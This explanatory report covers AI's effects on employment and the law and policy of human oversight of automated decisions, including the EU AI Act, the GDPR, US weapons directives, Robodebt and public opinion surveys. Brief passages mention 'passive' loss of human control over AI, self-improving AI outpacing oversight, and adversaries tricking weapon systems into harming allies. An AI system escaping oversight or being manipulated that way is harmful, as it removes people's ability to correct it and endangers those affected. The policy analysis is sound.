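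The evidence so far suggests that AI is reducing the employment of beginners, even though it helps them most and so might give companies a reason to hire more of them. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found in 2025 that employment of early-career workers in the occupations most exposed to AI began to fall around the time ChatGPT appeared. Other economists dispute how much of the fall is due to AI.

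One reason beginners might lose out is that AI can take over the simple work they learn from. Medical coders, for example, turn patients' records into standard codes for billing, and new coders learn by doing the simple cases. The RAND dissertation *Three Essays on Artificial Intelligence and Work in the U.S.* (2026) includes interviews at hospitals where AI now does those cases. These hospitals may need more expertise than before while losing their usual way of training people.

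#### The missing white-collar jobs

The largest recent estimate of a job shortfall comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, a labour research group, and RAISE US, a group that a former US commerce secretary co-founded. Irwin and Brown (2026) give its main figures in *1m+ missing jobs*. The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. According to the report, the shortfall comes from employers not hiring rather than from layoffs.

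AI may not explain the whole gap. Interest rates also rose, and many firms had hired far too many people during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

The report's figures on job advertisements are somewhat better evidence about AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. Across the whole economy, that share barely changed. Higher interest rates alone wouldn't obviously explain the difference, although the industries that use AI most may also have hired too many people during the pandemic.

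*Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (2026), an article in the Greek newspaper Ημέρα, gives another Burning Glass estimate. In finance, insurance, information technology and professional services, employment has fallen by about 2% since late 2022 while output has grown by about 16%, so output per worker has risen by about 18%. As in the pattern at the start of this section, customers are buying more, but not enough to keep everyone employed. The figures can't show how much of the rise in output per worker came from AI.

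In *Take the ‘messy’ job. It will pay off*, Garicano points out that US unemployment is 4.1%, only half a percentage point higher than when ChatGPT came out, and sees no sign of the mass job losses that AI executives have predicted. This is good evidence against a collapse in employment, but weaker evidence against a shortage of white-collar jobs, because a graduate who can't find an office job and works in a shop instead isn't unemployed.

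According to the RAND dissertation, American occupations with more exposure to AI grew faster between 2005 and 2023. The exception was work that consists of influencing and assisting people, which many people expect to be the safest. There, more exposed occupations grew more slowly. These findings don't settle how AI affects jobs, because nearly all of that period came before modern language models and a correlation can't show what AI caused.

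### When the bottleneck moves

Scientists already see AI speeding up only part of their work. In *AI in Science* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues from Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, the scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk.

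Codreanu and colleagues conclude from a survey of scientists that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as testing. If so, people who can run experiments should become more valuable, as the O-ring argument implies. But a longer backlog of untested ideas could also mean that AI suggests many that aren't worth testing. The survey answers are the scientists' own impressions, and two of the three organisations behind the survey belong to a company that sells AI.

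In mathematics and computer science, AI has taken over the part of the work many researchers would have expected to keep. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network, such as the cheapest way to lay cable between a group of towns. For decades, computer scientists looked for a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the size of the network. They had come extremely close before Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method in November 2026.

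Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes three researchers' account of their work with an OpenAI model. They say the main ideas came entirely from the model, "with minimal human intellectual intervention", and that they carefully checked the work, then simplified and clarified it.

Other recent papers divide the work in similar ways. *Flows in High Degree Places* (2026) addresses a related network problem. Claude Opus 5.5 found a first version of the algorithm, the human authors replaced parts of it with simpler ones, verified the results and wrote the paper, and a second AI proofread it. People did more of the thinking for *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026), developing the main ideas in discussions with an AI. All three accounts come from the researchers, the only people in a position to know how the work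 was divided.

People may soon no longer need to do the checking in this field. Aaronson's post also describes two AI proofs of a famous conjecture about algebraic computation, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. Both came with versions that a computer could verify, to a higher standard than journals normally require. When a program can check a proof, people don't have to check it themselves to know that it is right. They may still want a version they can understand, which is what Khanna, Putterman and Song worked on after checking. A chemist with a backlog of hypotheses still needs experiments to test most of them, because no program can yet certify them without one.

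### Forecasts for tasks and for whole occupations

In late 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers when machines would be able to do all human work. Some answered a question about every task and others a question about every occupation. In both cases, the machines had to do the work better and more cheaply than people, without help. These are the years by which the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance, along with those from a similar survey a year earlier:

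| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

The 69-year gap in the later survey is hard to justify, because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could do every occupation. Laws and public reluctance don't explain the gap, since both questions were explicitly about feasibility, not adoption.

The way AI Impacts asked the questions probably explains much of the gap between the forecasts for tasks and occupations. Researchers who forecast when machines could do every occupation had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and had to think of one likely to be among the last that machines could do. Thinking about a whole job brings to mind the parts that are hard to automate, which the phrase "every task" may not do. The forecasts also changed in a year, by 13 years for tasks and 48 for occupations.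 They predate AI agents that can finish a week's programming, so researchers might well give earlier dates now.

A whole occupation is likely to be automated long after its typical task, because it is fully automatable only when machines can do its hardest task. Suppose a job has 20 tasks, and each has a 90% chance of being automatable by 2040. If the chances are independent, there is only a 12% chance that machines will be able to do all 20 by then. In practice, an advance that helps automate one task often helps with others, which would raise that figure.

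The last tasks may also take the longest to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) presents a model in which automation depends on accumulating data. In cases where the model's economy becomes fully automated, the share of tasks that people do shrinks as a power of time. In the simplest version of such a curve, if that share took ten years to fall from 40% to 20%, it would take another 20 to reach 10% and 40 more to reach 5%. Wages in the model stagnate in the long run even though the economy grows explosively.

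Even when a machine can do a task, employers have to choose to use it. They may keep a person if a single error would be expensive enough, or if the computing power is worth more elsewhere. In Restrepo's model, people keep doing some supplementary work forever, even though machines could do it.

Employers expect to use AI in far more jobs than it will displace. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,500 employers for its *Future of Jobs Report 2027*. IT-Online's *One in seven will be left behind despite 89m net new jobs* (2026) reports that they expect to use AI in 79% of roles by 2032, but expect it to displace only about 18 million jobs worldwide, a little over 1% of the total, and to create about 19 million. Employers know their own plans but are less likely to foresee a new competitor that needs far fewer staff.

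Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a much more drastic forecast in 2025. According to Garicano, he said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment as high as 20% within five years. The figures so far show no sign of a rise that large, but the forecast runs until 2030.

Good pay today wouldn't rule out a sudden fall in wages later. Restrepo describes a transition where computing power is plentiful and firms automate each task as soon as software can do it. Workers who can still do something machines can't may earn a large premium, because everyone needs that work and no one else can supply it. Once software can do the last of their tasks, they have no other work to move to, and their wage drops at once to the cost of the computing power that could replace them. If computing power is scarce, firms automate the work gradually and wages change without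 sudden jumps.

Jobs can also become less valuable to workers before anyone is dismissed. *Replaceable but Employed* (Gans, 2026) models workers who value their work less once they know a machine could do it. Depending on how far wages adjust, either the employer pays them more to compensate or they bear part of the loss. A developer can profit from this effect by demonstrating a machine publicly before licensing it, because the demonstration makes employing people less attractive.

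## Law, responsibility and public opinion on human decisions

A government or company may want people to make a decision even if a machine would make it more accurately. Somebody may have to answer for the result, the person affected may deserve a hearing, or people may disagree about the goal or want to keep the power to change course. These are good reasons for people to control the machine, but only some call for a person to approve each decision.

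### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

People injured by a machine's mistake usually want compensation and an explanation. A company can provide both even if no employee approved the decision. Under a 2024 directive, EU countries must apply product liability rules to software, including AI, that goes on sale after 9 December 2026. An injured person can claim from the manufacturer without proving negligence, but must still prove the product was defective. However, a company can't go to prison or lose a medical licence, and a doctor who risks either may take more care. The extra care only helps if the doctor has enough time and information to reach a different decision from the AI's.

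Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, shows why people need a hearing. It compared the income that people on benefits had reported each fortnight with the annual total in their tax records. If the two didn't match, the system could spread the annual income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the ones when they had correctly claimed unemployment benefit. The government unlawfully claimed debts of about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people.

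An official who approved each demand using the same rule would have approved the same false debts. People needed to show their payslips to somebody with the power to cancel the debt, and the government needed to drop the rule. Holding hearings on request also takes much less work than having an official approve every decision. If people contest 3% of 100,000 decisions, an agency has to hold 3,000 hearings. But some people won't understand the letter or will be too ill to reply, and a later hearing can't undo every harm. A court has to hold a hearing in every case before it jails someone or takes a child from its parents.

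Accurate predictions also don't determine what a decision should aim for. Even if software could predict exactly how long each patient would live with a donated kidney, doctors might disagree about whether to give it to the patient who would gain the most years or the one who had waited longest. A health service can choose a policy once, in public, and apply it to everyone. If each doctor could overrule the allocation, patients' chances would depend on their doctor's values. Some choices belong to the patient, such as whether to accept a shorter life in return for less treatment. Each patient has to make those choices, but that doesn't require a doctor to check the software's prediction.

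The power to change course depends on control over the whole system. A hospital keeps that power if it can switch off its diagnostic software and still treat patients, which takes staff who can do the work unaided. Regular work without the software would probably prepare them better than approving its decisions. A House of Lords Library briefing describes how a society could gradually lose the power to change course, citing the 2025 International AI Safety Report on "passive" loss of control, in which people stop exercising proper oversight of AI.

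### What current rules require

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring, credit scoring and decisions on public benefits. Article 14 of the Act requires developers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, watch for faults, remain aware of automation bias, override any output and stop the system safely. For most systems, Article 14 doesn't require anyone to approve each decision.

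Systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces, are an exception. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each checker accepts 20% of false matches and their errors are independent, both will accept only 4%. But if both accept the same ones, the second check adds nothing. EU or national law can also lift the requirement as disproportionate for police, border and asylum work, which are some of the most likely uses.

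Article 14 does not apply yet. It was due to take effect for stand-alone systems on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed it, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. The Council of the EU's *Timeline* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on them. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 is therefore closer to a right to be heard than a requirement that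 a person approve every decision.

A company can't necessarily escape Article 22 by having an employee sign off the result. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a German credit agency that calculated how likely people were to repay loans. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it.

The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* reported that an early draft from the member states had dropped the change. The wider package is not yet law. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, but the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*.

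The US Defense Department uses a looser standard for weapons. Its directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon, and the crucial human judgment is the decision to authorise force before a weapon is deployed. For example, an officer might send out a drone to attack any enemy radar of a certain type within a set area for two hours. The officer would have judged the type of target, the place and the time without approving any particular strike.

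The department issued the directive in 2012 and updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered another update within 90 days, which could change the wording. The update was still pending on 24 July, when Tan (2026) published *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. The Democratic senator Ruben Gallego feared that a rushed revision would cut back testing and human judgment. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026) argued that adversaries might trick hastily fielded systems into harming friendly troops or civilians, so that allies would withdraw access to their bases.

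A Senate committee has tried to protect the phrase by writing it into a draft defence bill, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that the bill doesn't specify what human judgment would involve. One administration could require approval of each target and the next only approval of the mission, and both might claim to comply.

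Some American civilian rules are stricter as written. The Department of Homeland Security forbids its staff to rely solely on AI for arrests, searches or refusals of government benefits. But a revised directive lets the department's chief AI officer waive the ban where other laws and policies allow, according to MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits*.

#### The British call for human control

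On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four "guardrails" for an agreement that Britain wants from the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The first is that AI does what people want, and that people can tell when it is going wrong and step in. The others cover openness about risks, independent checks on developers, and public benefit.

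Burnham's main concern was AI that improves itself with little or no human involvement. His call for global action would allow a hospital to let software report scans on its own, provided people could detect a fault and stop the software. It is uncertain whether they could do the same with much more capable systems. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the government, told him that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

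The call has no legal force, and the United States may not join. President Donald Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Governments that fear falling behind a faster rival also have a reason to avoid committing themselves.

### Oversight that people can't provide

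Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy at the University of Michigan, argues that many oversight rules give people a job they can't do. Green examined 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). Some restricted decisions made solely by machines, some required officials to keep their discretion, and some demanded that human involvement be "meaningful". All relied on people to notice and correct a machine's mistakes, which experiments suggest people do badly.

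Green's second objection is that a weak safeguard can be worse than none. An agency can more easily defend using a faulty or controversial algorithm by promising that an official will make the final decision, even if the official almost never changes the result. When something goes wrong, the agency and the developer can then blame the official.

Part of this criticism applies to Article 14. It requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help them much. In the Volvo experiments, explicit instructions about the car's limits did not prevent crashes. The power to stop a system also protects people only once someone recognises that it should be stopped.

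But Green's evidence doesn't show that all oversight fails. Hospitals can monitor error rates across many patients without relying on a doctor to spot each mistake, and Article 14 is flexible enough to allow this. In the breast-screening trials, radiologists working with AI kept the same accuracy with much less reading. Green's criticism is strongest against rules that rely on a person to catch errors when no one has measured whether they do.

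### Who takes the blame

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, punishing the nearest human operator can protect the system and its makers. The title compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, although that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a passage that The Straits Times quotes, Elish writes that the operator "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities", whether by accident or by design.

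In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

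Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at her phone for much of the journey, and they named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about their tendency to become complacent. Only the driver faced a criminal charge, although Uber had left her alone to do a monotonous job at which people are known to fail.

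Elish's argument rests on case studies, so we can't tell from it how often this happens. Sometimes the people who designed the work do bear responsibility. After the Überlingen collision, a Swiss court convicted four employees of the air navigation company, three of them managers. In the Knight Capital case, the SEC penalised the firm, not the technician who missed a server.

Requiring a person to sign every decision makes it easy to find someone to blame, but that person may not have been able to prevent the harm. A radiologist who has ten seconds for each scan can do little about a fault in the software, while the developer can fix it and the hospital can allow more time. Making the developer and the hospital pay for such errors would give them a reason to make these changes. The radiologist would still be responsible for ignoring an obvious warning.

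### Testing the oversight and licensing the machine

Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to show that it suits the decision and produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way the agency plans. The public could then examine this justification, and the agency could go ahead only with democratic approval.

To test its oversight of an algorithm, an agency would need to compare the algorithm alone, officials alone and the two together, at the pace and error rate of real work. If the algorithm alone does best, the agency can't justify human review by its accuracy, though it might still need hearings. If officials can't catch a dangerous type of error, the agency might have to do without the algorithm. It would also need to repeat the test when the developer released a new version or officials' workload doubled. Small agencies might struggle with the cost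 of testing, but several using the same algorithm could share it.

A more radical proposal is to drop the supervising doctor and license the AI. Bressman, Shachar and colleagues (2025), in *Software as a Medical Practitioner*, suggest that governments regulate autonomous clinical AI more like doctors, who pass examinations, practise under supervision before they work alone, and can lose their licence. A bill in the US Congress, the Healthy Technology Act of 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the federal drug regulator had cleared the system.

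Utah began a limited trial of the idea in January 2026, allowing AI from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions for about 190 common medicines. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine, after which the system can work alone. If they find no errors in 250, the true error rate p could still be as high as the value that satisfies

(1 − p)²⁵⁰ = 0.05

which is about 1.2%. At that rate, 100,000 renewals would include about 1,200 errors. To rule out an error rate above 0.1% with the same confidence, doctors would have to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a mistake. Most errors in renewing a routine prescription may be harmless, so 250 could be enough to start with, but only if somebody keeps checking samples afterwards.

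Medical licensing is hard to apply to software. A bad doctor harms only their own patients, while a faulty program can make the same mistake in every clinic that uses it. A developer can also change the program overnight, so each licence would have to cover a particular version and a defined set of tasks. Licensing would regulate the system instead of requiring approval for each decision, but patients would have no remedy unless the law also specified who must pay for mistakes.

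### Which decisions people want a person to make

In December 2022, the Pew Research Center surveyed about 11,000 American adults on AI in hiring and medicine. Many of the figures don't add up to 100% because some respondents were unsure or saw no difference.

| Question | Against AI | For AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI makes the final hiring decision | 71% oppose | 7% favour |
| AI reviews job applications | 41% oppose | 28% favour |
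| AI treats all applicants alike | 15% say worse than people | 47% say better |
| Own doctor relies on AI for diagnosis and treatment | 60% uncomfortable | 39% comfortable |
| AI's effect on medical mistakes | 27% expect more | 40% expect fewer |

People evidently have reasons to oppose AI besides doubts about its performance. At least a third of respondents were uncomfortable with AI but didn't expect it to lead to more medical mistakes. People also objected much more to AI making the final hiring decision than to AI sorting the applications. But if AI rejects most applicants before anyone reads their applications, it has made the final decision about those applicants.

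These attitudes may have changed since the survey, which took place weeks after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day were asking ChatGPT about health. But people who ask for advice still make the decision themselves, so heavy use doesn't show that they would let AI decide.

#### When people know the machine is accurate

Some experiments control for accuracy by telling participants how well the machine performs. Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, offered students a free stress assessment and told them that the provider had been right in 82% to 85% of earlier cases. When the provider was a doctor, 40% signed up, compared with about 26% when it was a computer. In other experiments, people worried that a machine would overlook what was unique about them. Their resistance disappeared when the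 AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

Bigman and Gray's *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018) reports nine studies about choices in driving, law, medicine and war that could lead to death or loss of freedom. Participants preferred human decision-makers even when the machine's decision turned out well. Presenting the machine as more expert or limiting it to advice reduced this aversion somewhat, but it was hard to eliminate.

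Other studies found more willingness to accept machines. *In AI We Trust?* (Araujo et al., 2020) presented a sample of Dutch adults with specific decisions in health, justice and the media. The participants worried about automated decisions in general, but often rated the machine's decision as highly as a human expert's, or higher. People may therefore reject the idea of a machine deciding and still accept a particular decision that seems reasonable.

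Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested the demand for a hearing more directly in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. Participants thought legal proceedings before a human judge were fairer than those before an AI. The gap shrank when the AI judge held a hearing and gave decisions that people could understand. It also seemed to come largely from the belief that a human judge would be more accurate and thorough. If so, strong evidence of an AI judge's accuracy might remove much of the objection, although people facing prison might react differently from participants imagining a trial.

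Surveys also suggest that many people would accept safeguards other than a human decision. In 2025 the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, two British research organisations, reported that 72% of the UK public would be more comfortable with AI if laws regulated it. About two-thirds would be more comfortable if there were procedures for appealing against AI decisions.

People's comfort with a safeguard is a poor guide to whether it works. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast students' test scores and paid them for accuracy. Participants were much more willing to use a statistical model if they could adjust its forecasts, but the size of the adjustment allowed made little difference. An agency could therefore win public acceptance of an automated system by including a human reviewer who has too little power to correct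 a serious error.
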